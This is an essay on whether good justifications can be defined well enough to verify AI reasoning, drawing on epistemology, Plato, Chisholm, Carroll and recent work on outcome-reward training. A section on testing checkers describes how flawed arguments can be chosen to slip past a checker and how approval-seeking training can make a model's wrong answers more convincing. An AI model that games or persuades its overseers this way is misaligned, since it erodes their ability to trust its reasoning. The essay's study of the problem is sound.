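# Whether good justifications can be defined precisely enough to verify AI reasoning

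## The task of judging the reasons an AI gives

A language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. It can answer a question and give reasons for its answer, such as the steps of a calculation, the evidence for a diagnosis or the proof of a theorem. These reasons are the answer's justification, and they are judged by whether they support it. A checker, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, then has to decide whether to accept the justification.

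A checker can ask whether an AI's answer is true, whether the reasons given support it, and whether those reasons produced it. An answer can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. For example, a pupil might remember from last week that 16/64 equals 1/4, write that down, and then add a correct division to satisfy the teacher. The answer is true and the division supports it, but the pupil got the answer from memory. Which conditions matter depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who needs the value of one fraction only needs the answer to be true, while someone who plans to rely on the same method again also needs the reasons to be good.

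### A right answer from a wrong rule

Another pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, since dividing top and bottom by 16 also gives 1/4. But the same rule turns 12/24 into 1/4 by striking out the 2s, when the correct answer is 1/2.

Algebra shows when the rule works. If the numerator is 10a + b and the denominator is 10b + c, where b is the shared digit, striking out b leaves a/c. This equals the original fraction only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 12/24, the left side is 44 and the right side is 20. Leaving aside trivial cases such as cancelling final zeros, the rule works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The rule would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up of those four.

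An answer can be true or false, and the reasons for it can be good or bad, which gives four cases. The table lists them and shows what a checker learns from an answer key, meaning an independent source of the correct answer.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | 16/64 = 1/4, by dividing top and bottom by 16. The answer matches the key. | 16/64 = 1/4, by striking out the 6s. The answer matches the key. |
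| **False answer** | 12/24 = 1/3, copied from a reliable textbook with a misprint on this line. The answer does not match the key. | 12/24 = 1/4, by striking out the 2s. The answer does not match the key. |

An answer key can show whether an answer is right, but only a checker who reads the reasoning can tell whether a right answer came from a sound calculation. Language models do produce right answers from faulty reasoning, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reproduces several examples from a training run. In one problem, Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model correctly found that 120 pages were left to read. It then subtracted 90 from 60 to get a reading speed of minus 30 pages an hour, dropped the minus sign without comment and arrived at the right answer of 4 hours.

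Some graders therefore mark the answer and the reasoning separately. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) instructs its judge model to mark reasoning as wrong or only partly correct if it takes a serious false step before reaching the right answer. The judge can still mark broadly valid reasoning as correct if an arithmetic or copying slip at the end makes the answer wrong.

### Valid, sound and fallible reasons

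Logicians have an exact standard for deductive arguments. *Validity and Soundness*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The entry's example has two false premises, that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and the conclusion that every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid because the premises would guarantee the conclusion if they were true, but it is unsound because they are false.

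The cancelling pupil's argument is unsound on any reading. If the pupil assumes that striking out a shared digit leaves a fraction unchanged, the argument is valid but that premise is false. If the pupil does not assume this, the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion is still true, as the conclusions of unsound arguments often are. For example, someone could have argued during John Paul II's papacy that he was a pope because all popes reside at the Vatican and he resided there. That conclusion was true, but it did not follow from the premises, since the same form of argument would imply that any other Vatican resident was a pope.

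An open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains that an argument can be shown to be invalid without examining its form only when its premises are true and its conclusion is false. This limits how much an answer key can help in checking reasoning. The given facts in a school problem are true by stipulation, so a wrong answer shows that a deductive solution has a fault somewhere, whether a misread fact, a false assumption, an invalid step or a copying slip, but not where the fault is. A right answer doesn't show whether the steps are correct.

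Most reasons people give are weaker than a deduction. *Epistemic Justification*, an introductory chapter by Long, uses the case of Jane, who sees what looks like a tree and believes that a tree is there. Her experience is a good reason for the belief, though a realistic hallucination could have given her the same experience with no tree present. Such a justification is fallible, meaning that it supports a belief without guaranteeing it, so a person can have good reasons for something false. The copied misprint in the table is an example. If soundness were the only standard for good reasons, the cell for good reasons and a false answer would be empty, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion.

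Fallibilism in its general form holds that no belief is ever conclusively justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, almost all contemporary epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept it, and most of them still think that people know a good deal. The thesis extends to mathematics. The equation 2 + 2 = 4 could not be false, but someone may believe it on the word of an unreliable teacher, and even a person working through a proof can make a mistake. A checker's verdict on a proof can therefore be uncertain even when the proof's subject matter is certain.

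A checker can make two kinds of error. It can approve a wrong answer or a flawed argument (false acceptance), or it can reject a right answer or a good argument (false rejection). False rejection can occur even when the checker only compares an answer with a key. A program that looks for an exact match of symbols will reject 1 − √2 when the key has −√2 + 1. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) handled this problem by asking a second model whether the two expressions were equivalent. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a grader who looks only at answers may penalise a correct chain of reasoning over a rounding error.

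False acceptance of arguments is the harder problem in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. One error rate means little without the other, since a checker that rejects every argument never accepts a bad one.

### Knowledge and luck

Philosophers have studied the related question of what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Long gives the example of Kim, who learns that her husband has been in a terrible car accident and believes he is unharmed only because she wants it to be true. Even if he is unharmed, she does not know it. The traditional explanation is that she lacks justification. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) sets out the traditional account, on which a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true,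 S believes P, and S is justified in believing P.

The American philosopher Edmund Gettier then described people who meet all three conditions and still do not know. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true and he had strong evidence for it, but his evidence was about Jones.

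The argument works only if a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. It also requires that justification carry over to whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief. Someone could reject the first assumption by requiring justification to guarantee truth, but then Jane's belief about the tree would not count as knowledge, and neither would most other things people ordinarily claim to know.

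*Knowledge*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, gives the British philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1948 version of a simpler example. A man looks at a stopped clock when its hands happen to show the right time, and he assumes the clock is working. If it has always been reliable, he has good reason for his belief about the time, and that belief is true, but he does not know what time it is. Unlike the pupil who strikes out the 6s, who follows a bad rule, the man reasons as any sensible person would, yet he is still right only by luck.

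Part of the idea predates Gettier's 1963 paper. In *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion*, Russell argued in 1912 that a true belief is not knowledge if it is deduced from a false belief or reached by a fallacious step from true premises. Verhaegh's *Justified True Belief* (2025) traces the search for an exact definition of knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. But after Gettier's paper, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists came to regard the traditional definition as refuted, and many proposed repairs.

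Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, proposed adding the condition that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false, which a checker can use directly. This rules out Smith's case, and also that of the man at the clock if he inferred the time from the false belief that the clock was working. A checker who looks for false steps would also catch Jo's reading speed of minus 30 pages an hour. But the condition does not rule out an example in the OpenStax chapter, in which a driver passes through a film set full of barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, and he infers this from nothing false. The problem is a fact about his surroundings that is not in his reasoning, so a checker who reads only the reasoning will miss it.

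Not everyone thinks such cases call for a repair. Norton, in *Epistemic Fallibilism*, describes the large literature on them as a failure to accept the consequences of fallibilism. This view has some merit, because if good reasons can sometimes lead to a false belief, they can presumably also lead to a true one by luck. A checker whose job is to judge reasons doesn't need to settle the dispute about knowledge, since both sides can agree that the man had good reason to trust the clock.

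### How a model comes to give reasons

A language model writes its reasons and its answer by the same process, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, write π(y | x) for the probability of token y after text x. The stated reasoning is the text that sets out steps towards the answer, and researchers call it a chain of thought when it comes before the answer. Because the model takes earlier text into account, a chain of thought can influence the answer, but the procedure does not guarantee that it will.

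Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a problem has an answer key, the program can score the final answer and ignore the reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this approach.

A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had the model write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to this format, but deliberately did not constrain what the reasoning contained. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning was sometimes hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

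The arithmetic of training shows why the reasons escape direct pressure. In the simplified rule that Barzilai and colleagues analyse, each reply changes the model's parameters in proportion to

V × Σₛ ∇ log π(yₛ | xₛ₋₁),

where yₛ is the token at position s, xₛ₋₁ is all the text before it, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the token more probable. V is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The same V multiplies the term for every token. If a reply strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and reaches 1/4, training makes the striking-out more probable along with the answer.

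Training still puts indirect pressure on the steps. Barzilai and colleagues show that it reinforces a step if taking it makes a correct final answer more likely, and suppresses the step if taking it makes one less likely. On a wide range of fractions, striking out shared digits usually fails, so training would tend to remove the habit. But if the model trained only on the four fractions where the trick works, and sometimes made mistakes when dividing properly, it would learn to strike out digits instead. The proofs concern an idealised model that chooses among a fixed set of operations. In that model, training finds the correct steps when they bring a clear advantage and can settle on wrong ones when they do not.

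Researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct answers also promotes correct reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it does. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of task, then gave its reasoning to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. If the reasoning is complete enough to stand alone, the second model should give the same answer both times. After training, the two answers agreed less often on 17 of the 40 tasks, and agreement rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. They attribute this to the model being able to learn many of the tasks without using its reasoning. Adding rewards for reasoning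 that stands alone and for reasoning that affects the answer improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

Developers can also reward individual steps of reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the scorer of these steps is usually itself a trained model, which may be biased and which the model under training may learn to exploit. The scorer also has to tell good steps from bad ones, and it is unclear whether it must be able to define a good justification to recognise one. Logic defines valid deduction exactly, but that definition doesn't cover Jane's reason for believing in the tree, and Russell warned in 1912 that a very precise definition of knowledge "should not be sought". It is also unclear how far a system's record of true answers supports the reasons it gives.

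## Whether a checker needs a definition of a good justification

Teachers, journal referees and magistrates routinely judge arguments, though few of them could define a good one. If their verdicts have any value, a person or program that scores an AI's reasoning may not need a definition either. Philosophers have debated the general form of this question since Plato, mostly using knowledge or virtue as the example, and their arguments apply to checkers with little change.

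### Socrates asks for a standard

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. A labourer had killed a servant in a drunken quarrel. The father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what he should do, and the labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it is impious for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro is certain that he is acting piously. Cohen notes in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that the need for a definition arises from this lawsuit, because Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure he isn't acting impiously.

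Euthyphro first answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer, whoever that may be. Socrates replies that he asked for the general idea that makes every pious act pious, not for two or three examples. He wants to use that idea to judge any action, Euthyphro's or anyone else's. The request is reasonable here because Euthyphro's example is the act in dispute, so citing it cannot persuade relatives who already think it impious.

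Socrates adds that people settle disagreements about numbers by calculating and disagreements about weight by using a scale, but they quarrel when they disagree about what is just or good. A definition of piety would settle disagreements about piety as a scale settles those about weight. Two graders who disagree about whether an AI's evidence supports its diagnosis are in much the same position as Euthyphro and his relatives, and a definition of good evidence would give them a standard to judge it by.

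Euthyphro later proposes that piety is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first, so he has named something that happens to pious things without explaining what makes them pious. The same objection applies to defining a good justification as one that all competent checkers accept. If checkers accept a justification because it is good, their acceptance is a sign of its quality but doesn't define it. If their acceptance is what makes it good, they could never be wrong when they all agree. But mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood did not point out the error in it until 1890.

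Plato pressed the demand further in another dialogue, the *Meno*. Socrates says he cannot know whether virtue can be taught until he knows what virtue is, just as someone who has no idea who Meno is cannot know whether Meno is handsome or rich. Meno asks how people can search for a thing when they do not know what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. This is a problem for anyone who insists on a definition first, because a person who cannot already tell good justifications from bad ones cannot tell whether a proposed definition is right.

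### The charge of fallacy

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966 that Socrates' demand for definitions rests on a mistake. He attacked two assumptions, which Wolfsdorf quotes. The first is that people who know they are applying a word correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it. The second is that examples are no use for finding out what the word means. The first supports the second, because if nobody can know that an act is pious without already having the criterion, nobody can collect pious acts to learn from. Geach replied that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words in which we express them, and that a set of examples can be more useful than a formal definition.

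A regress argument supports Geach. The logicians' definition of validity contains the word "impossible", so a checker who applies the definition has to know what that word means. If every correct use of a word required a criterion, the checker would also need one for "impossible", and then one for each word in that criterion. Either the criteria never end or people sometimes apply a word correctly without one.

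Prior (1998) defends Plato in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, arguing that the supposed fallacy is a harmless consequence of what Plato meant by knowledge. The argument relies on the *Meno*'s distinction between knowledge and opinion. Socrates says there that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there as well as a guide who knows it. He considers true opinions less valuable only because people tend to lose them until they work out why they are true. On this reading, a checker without a definition could still get every verdict right, and would lack only an explanation of why each verdict was right.

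This defends Plato's position but concedes most of what a checker needs. An examiner can mark papers correctly with only true opinions, provided that a clever pupil can't argue the examiner out of them.

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had made Geach's complaint three decades earlier, in the lecture notes known as the *Blue Book*, which Futter lists among its early statements. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein also questioned whether the things a word applies to always share a feature that a definition could capture. Board games, card games, ball games and a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall are all games, but he could find no feature that they all share. Not all of them have winners, for example, and not all of them need skill, since some need only luck. He thought they were alike in the way members of a family are, where one has the same nose as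 a second and the same walk as a third. He called this family resemblance.

William Kennick applied the idea to art in *Does Traditional Aesthetics Rest on a Mistake?* (1958), which questions the assumption that all works of art have a common nature. He imagined sending someone into a warehouse full of pictures, tools, furniture and stones to bring out the works of art. Most people would do this fairly well. If they were asked instead to bring out everything with "significant form", one of the definitions of art at the time, they would not know what to bring.

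Good justifications might resemble one another in this way. Any two of a proof, an eyewitness report, a blood test and an argument from precedent have features in common, but perhaps no feature is common to all four. Resemblance is a poor guide to quality, though. Pupils strike out the 6s in 16/64 because it looks like cancelling a common factor, but the method is invalid. Failing to find a common feature also doesn't show that none exists. The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed in 1978 that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which covers more of Wittgenstein's cases than one might expect. Wittgenstein also accepted that people can draw an exact boundary for a particular purpose. Logicians did this for validity, so a checker who only has to judge deductions can use their definition without needing a general definition of good reasons.

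### The problem of the criterion

Anyone who defines a good justification needs a reason to think the definition is right, and the ancient Greek sceptics doubted that anyone could give such a reason. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (around AD 200), Sextus Empiricus listed five patterns of argument that lead people to suspend judgement: discrepancy, infinite regress, relativity, hypothesis and circular reasoning.

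Of Agrippa's five skeptical modes, regress, hypothesis and circularity matter most here. If a developer trusts a checker because a panel of experts agrees with it, a critic can ask why the developer trusts the panel. The developer may name another authority, then another to support that one, and so on without end. The developer may instead assume that the panel is reliable, but the critic can just as easily assume that it isn't. Or the developer may argue that the panel is reliable because its verdicts match the checker's, which is circular because the panel was the reason for trusting the checker.

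Sextus applied the same reasoning to criteria of truth. People who disagree about which criterion is correct need an agreed criterion to settle the disagreement, but they can't agree on one until they have settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* quotes a comparison he used against philosophers who trusted the senses: someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him cannot say whether it is a good likeness.

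He suspended judgement on whether there are criteria, because the arguments on each side seemed equally plausible. Denying that there are any, he thought, would be as dogmatic as asserting that there are some. Two modern scholars, Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat, inferred from his position that a sceptic with no belief in a criterion cannot believe even that the bath water is tepid. The encyclopedia also rejects this inference. People can have a criterion while doubting that they have one. The Epicureans, for instance, counted perception as a criterion, and a person who doubts their theory can still perceive things. In the same way, someone may be able to sort good arguments from bad without being able to state or defend a rule for doing it. Other people who rely on the verdicts will still want some evidence of this ability.

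The demand for a criterion may also come partly from a metaphor. According to Tigani's *Criterion of truth and common beliefs*, the Greek word *kritērion* meant a law court before philosophers adopted it and modelled their new concept on rulers and scales. Tigani argues that this comparison with instruments made it seem natural that a criterion of truth must exist and must have authority over ordinary judgements. A ruler settles whether a wall is straight without anyone having to argue for either side, whereas a court decides a contested case after hearing both. Some checking resembles measuring, such as comparing a number with an answer key. Assessing whether a blood test supports a diagnosis is more like a court's work, and courts reach defensible verdicts with partial rules and past cases.

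### Starting from rules or from cases

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), he borrowed an image from Descartes, who compared beliefs to a pile of apples in which the rotten ones may spoil the rest. To sort the apples, a person needs a method for telling good from bad. But methods can be good or bad too, and the obvious way to test one is to check whether it sorts the apples correctly. Anyone who can check that already knows which apples are good, so a sceptic will ask why they needed a method.

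Chisholm separated the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it, and described three responses. A particularist starts with cases of knowledge and works out criteria from them. A methodist starts with a criterion and uses it to decide which cases are knowledge. A sceptic holds that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer either.

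Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. A developer who writes a marking scheme and grades everything by it is acting as a methodist. One who collects expert-marked arguments and trains a scorer to give the same marks is acting as a particularist.

Chisholm had two objections to methodism. A methodist adopts a broad rule before having any reason to prefer it to another, which makes the choice arbitrary. The rule may also reject good beliefs. His example was the empiricist rule that knowledge of the world must come from the senses. As David Hume applied it, this rule left people knowing little beyond their own present sensations. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared such a result to a road that ends in a coal pit. A traveller may follow the wrong road for a long time without suspicion, but needs no great judgement to see the mistake on reaching the pit. Likewise, nobody needs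 a theory of equivalent expressions to see that the grading program is wrong to reject 1 − √2 because the key has −√2 + 1.

Chisholm therefore chose particularism. He began with things that people plainly know, such as what they now see and remember, and looked for principles that fit them. One principle, from Augustine, was that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them unless the occasion gives grounds for suspicion. Chisholm admitted that his first formulations were too permissive and would need many more conditions. He compared the work to Aristotle's formulation of the rules of the syllogism. We adjust such rules until they allow the arguments we know to be good and exclude the ones we know to be bad.

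He admitted that when the methodist and the sceptic say he started in the wrong place, he could not reply without assuming his own starting point. "We can deal with the problem only by begging the question," he wrote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains why the other two positions also beg the question. The methodist assumes a criterion without support, and the sceptic assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other, which the particularist and the methodist both deny.

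The philosopher Robert Amico objected that Chisholm had given no independent reason to prefer particularism. Chisholm answered that it at least lets people construct a reasonable account of knowledge, while the other two approaches make no progress. He also accepted that someone might find a better form of methodism.

Amico is right that this will not persuade a sceptic, but it may still be enough for a checker. A developer choosing between two checkers needs a reason to prefer one, and a sceptical argument that counts equally against both does not affect the choice. Particularism does require cases that informed people are confident about. School arithmetic has plenty of these, more than other subjects do.

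### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

A particularist has trouble when a judgment about a seemingly clear case turns out to be mistaken. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a procedure that allows both rules and judgments about cases to be revised. People amend a rule when it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman accepted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless, because rules and accepted inferences needed no justification beyond their agreement with each other. John Rawls later called this state of agreement reflective equilibrium.

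For example, a marker applying the procedure to arithmetic solutions begins with the rule that every line must follow from the given facts or from earlier lines.

1. **A pupil writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56", then adds 4 and gets 60.** The rule excludes this solution, because 7 × 8 is not 54. But the pupil corrected the slip and used only the correct figure, and the marker is confident that the solution is good. The marker amends the rule so that it covers only the lines on which the conclusion depends.
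2. **A pupil has to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99.** The pupil notices that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4², and concludes that the sum of the first fifty odd numbers is 50², or 2,500. The answer is right, and at first the marker thinks the reasoning is good too. The amended rule excludes it, since four examples do not establish a pattern for all numbers.
3. **The marker considers relaxing the rule to allow such patterns.** The relaxed rule would also allow someone to conclude that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it is prime for every whole number from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The marker keeps the rule and changes the verdict on the odd numbers, which now counts as a good guess in need of a proof.

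In the first step the marker changed the rule to fit a case, and in the last step changed a verdict to fit the rule. By the end, both the rule and the verdicts had improved, though the marker never had a complete definition.

Rules and verdicts can be in balance and still both be wrong. In 1980 the American philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, both as a rule and in particular cases, and still accept it after reflection. The pupil who has met only the four fractions for which striking out digits works is in the same position, and meeting 12/24 would upset the balance. Goodman's procedure therefore depends on which cases people happen to consider, and works best when somebody looks for cases where the rule might fail.

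### Why no list of rules is ever enough

Even a complete and correct set of rules would leave something for the checker to do. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed why in a short dialogue of 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

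- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles says that Z must be true if A and B are. The Tortoise offers to accept that statement too if Achilles writes it in his notebook as another premise, C. Achilles does so and says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, but the Tortoise asks why.

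| Premises the Tortoise has accepted | What he wants in writing before he will accept Z |
|---|---|
| A and B | C: if A and B are true, Z must be true |
| A, B and C | D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true |
| A, B, C and D | E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true |

Every new line has the same form: if all the premises so far are true, then Z is true. Each line then becomes a premise itself, so another line is needed. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says several million are still to come.

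No philosopher or logician published a reply to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), who introduce it as a classic text in the philosophy of logic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* sets out the usual reading, that a logical system needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The rule here is modus ponens, which allows a reasoner to conclude Q from "if P then Q" and P. Achilles' mistake was to let the Tortoise turn this rule into another premise, C. The argument from A and B to Z was already valid without C. The Tortoise refused to draw the conclusion, and adding premises cannot do that for him.

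Peter Winch, a British philosopher of social science quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, argued more broadly that learning to infer "is learning to do something" and that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a human activity. A computer program applies modus ponens by carrying out the operation, without consulting a further rule that tells it to do so. A critic could cite the program against Winch because its rules are entirely explicit, but listing the operation among the premises would not make the program perform it.

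Carroll's regress suggests that a definition can't replace judgement altogether. A checker with an exact definition of a good justification must still judge whether an argument meets it, and at some point must do so without looking up another rule. A good definition is still useful because it can replace a hard judgement, such as whether a ten-page argument is convincing, with many easy ones, such as whether two lines of symbols match. People and machines make far fewer mistakes with the easy judgements.

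### Whether there is one thing to define

A checker looking for a definition might first ask whether "justified" names a single property. William Alston, a philosopher who had defended a theory of justification for much of his career, came to think it doesn't. In *Beyond "Justification"* (2005), he argued that philosophers who seem to disagree about justification are often talking about different good features of a belief. The believer may have adequate evidence for it, have formed it reliably, be able to defend it when challenged, or have been conscientious in reaching it. Alston thought that each of these is worth having and that a belief can have some without the others. He recommended dropping the word and studying the features separately.

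Checkers can partly follow this advice. A grader can give separate marks for evidence, correct steps and openness about uncertainty, and a reader who cares most about one can look at that mark. But a checker often has to accept or reject the reasoning as a whole, and then somebody must decide how much each feature counts, which brings back much of what a definition was meant to settle. The philosophers Alston described may also be talking about the same thing after all. Nearly all of them would agree that Kim's wishful belief about her husband is not justified, which is hard to explain if each of them means something different by "justified".

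In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson held that knowledge is real and unified but cannot be broken down into simpler parts. He compared it to colour. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can complete the formula "red is coloured plus something else" without using the idea of red again. Likewise, everyone who knows something has a true belief, but it does not follow that some further ingredient turns true belief into knowledge. Philosophers had long failed to repair the traditional definition after Gettier, and Williamson took this as evidence that no such definition exists. People can still tell knowledge from ignorance without one, just as they can pick out red things.

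The record of failed definitions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the problem may be difficult rather than impossible. The comparison with red also overstates how reliable a checker is. Most people can be trusted to identify red in daylight, and a manufacturer can settle doubtful cases by holding the cloth against a standard sample. No such sample exists for a good argument about the causes of inflation. Williamson also argued that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. If he is right, a checker may correctly recognise a good justification but be unable to tell from the inside that its verdict isn't mistaken. Any assurance has to come from testing the checker from outside.

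### Testing a checker that has no definition

An obvious way to test a checker is to compare its verdicts with those of informed people on arguments they are confident about, including some that reach the right answer for bad reasons. High agreement is informative only if the sample contains plenty of bad arguments. Two checkers that each accept 90% of arguments at random will agree 82% of the time, because both accept 81% of the arguments and both reject 1%.

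The checker's verdict should also stay the same when someone changes the names in a problem, reorders independent steps or replaces a confident tone with a hesitant one, because none of these changes affects how well the reasoning supports the conclusion. A checker that accepts everything would pass this test, so the tester also needs small changes that do matter. For example, replacing 16/64 with 12/24 in the cancelling pupil's solution alters only a few digits but makes the conclusion false.

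A track record requires more, because someone must find out independently which arguments were flawed. One way is to take sound arguments and break a single step in each, so that the tester knows where every flaw is. If a checker rejects all of 300 such arguments, that is good evidence but doesn't prove the checker is perfect. A checker that accepts 1% of flawed arguments would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A track record is hard to assemble in philosophy, because experts dispute which arguments are flawed.

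All three tests use familiar cases, so a checker's success on them is a weaker guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones. Two checkers can agree about every argument in the sample and disagree on the first new kind, just as the pupil who strikes out digits and the pupil who divides get different answers once they leave the four special fractions. A written rule has some advantage here, because anyone can work out in advance what it implies for a new case, though the implication can still be wrong. People have reason to trust the rule on new cases only if they understand why it worked on the old ones, which they can't learn from a list of past successes.

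Recognition is weakest against arguments selected to persuade. Suppose an arguer writes 500 flawed arguments for the same false conclusion and privately tries each one on a copy of the checker that accepts 1% of flawed arguments. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the arguer can then present that one. Training that rewards a model for winning approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, by making the model's wrong answers more convincing. An arguer can also search for gaps in a written rule, but a person who discovers such a gap can find and amend the faulty line, which isn't possible when the checker merely found the argument convincing.

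## Choosing a standard: evidence, coherence or reliability

A checker who wants a written rule can take one from any of four philosophical theories of justification. Suppose a haulier asks an AI system whether a 32-tonne lorry may cross a bridge, and the system replies that it may because the latest inspection report gives a limit of 40 tonnes. A checker could ask whether the report supports the answer (evidentialism), whether each figure can be traced to a trustworthy source (foundationalism), whether the reply is consistent with itself and with other information about the bridge (coherentism), or how often the system answers such questions correctly (reliabilism). Philosophers wrote these theories about people's beliefs, but a checker can use them without deciding whether an AI system believes anything.

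### Evidence and its sources

The American philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave evidentialism its best-known modern form in 1985. On their view, a person is justified in believing a proposition, disbelieving it or suspending judgement exactly when that attitude fits the evidence the person has at the time. An evidentialist checker would read the inspection report and decide how well it supports the reply. All the available evidence counts, including what the reply left out. If another page of the report lowers the limit to 30 tonnes during repairs, and repairs are under way, the evidence supports "no". If the report gives no limit, the system should have said that it didn't know, even if the lorry would cross safely.

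The hardest case for evidentialism is forgotten evidence. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief and still holds it, but has forgotten how they came to believe it. Most adults are in this position about Lincoln's year of birth, and their belief still seems justified. Evidentialists reply that such people do have evidence, because the date feels familiar and they know their memory for such things is usually right. This is a fair reply, but it relies on memory's track record, which is what reliabilists wanted to count. It also works less well for a language model that states a fact from its training without a source, since the model can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

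Goldman also wanted a theory of justification to use only terms such as "true", "causes" and "probable" (in the sense of frequency), and not terms such as "justified" or "has good grounds". Evidentialism doesn't meet this demand, because it doesn't explain what it means for a belief to "fit" the evidence. The definition wouldn't help two graders who disagree about whether a blood test supports a diagnosis, though numerical measures of support can sometimes narrow the disagreement.

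A person can also have good evidence for a belief but hold it for an unrelated reason. Conee and Feldman therefore called a belief well-founded only if the person bases it on evidence that supports it. A checker who reads only the AI's reply can judge whether the evidence supports the answer, but not whether the evidence led the AI to it.

The inspection report needs support too, and so does whatever supports it. Sextus described this infinite regress of reasons, which differs from the regress of rules that Achilles faced. Foundationalists hold that the chain of reasons stops at beliefs whose support does not come from other beliefs. Descartes wanted these to be self-evident, but few ordinary beliefs are self-evident or follow from beliefs that are. Modern foundationalists such as Chisholm accept weaker starting points, including what a person now sees or remembers, and allow later evidence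 to overturn them.

A foundationalist checker traces each statement in the reply to a list of acceptable starting points, such as signed reports, facts given in the question and definitions. In the bridge example, the 40-tonne figure comes from the report and the 32-tonne figure comes from the haulier, who may have given the lorry's weight without its load. A checker who checked only that 32 is less than 40 would miss that possibility.

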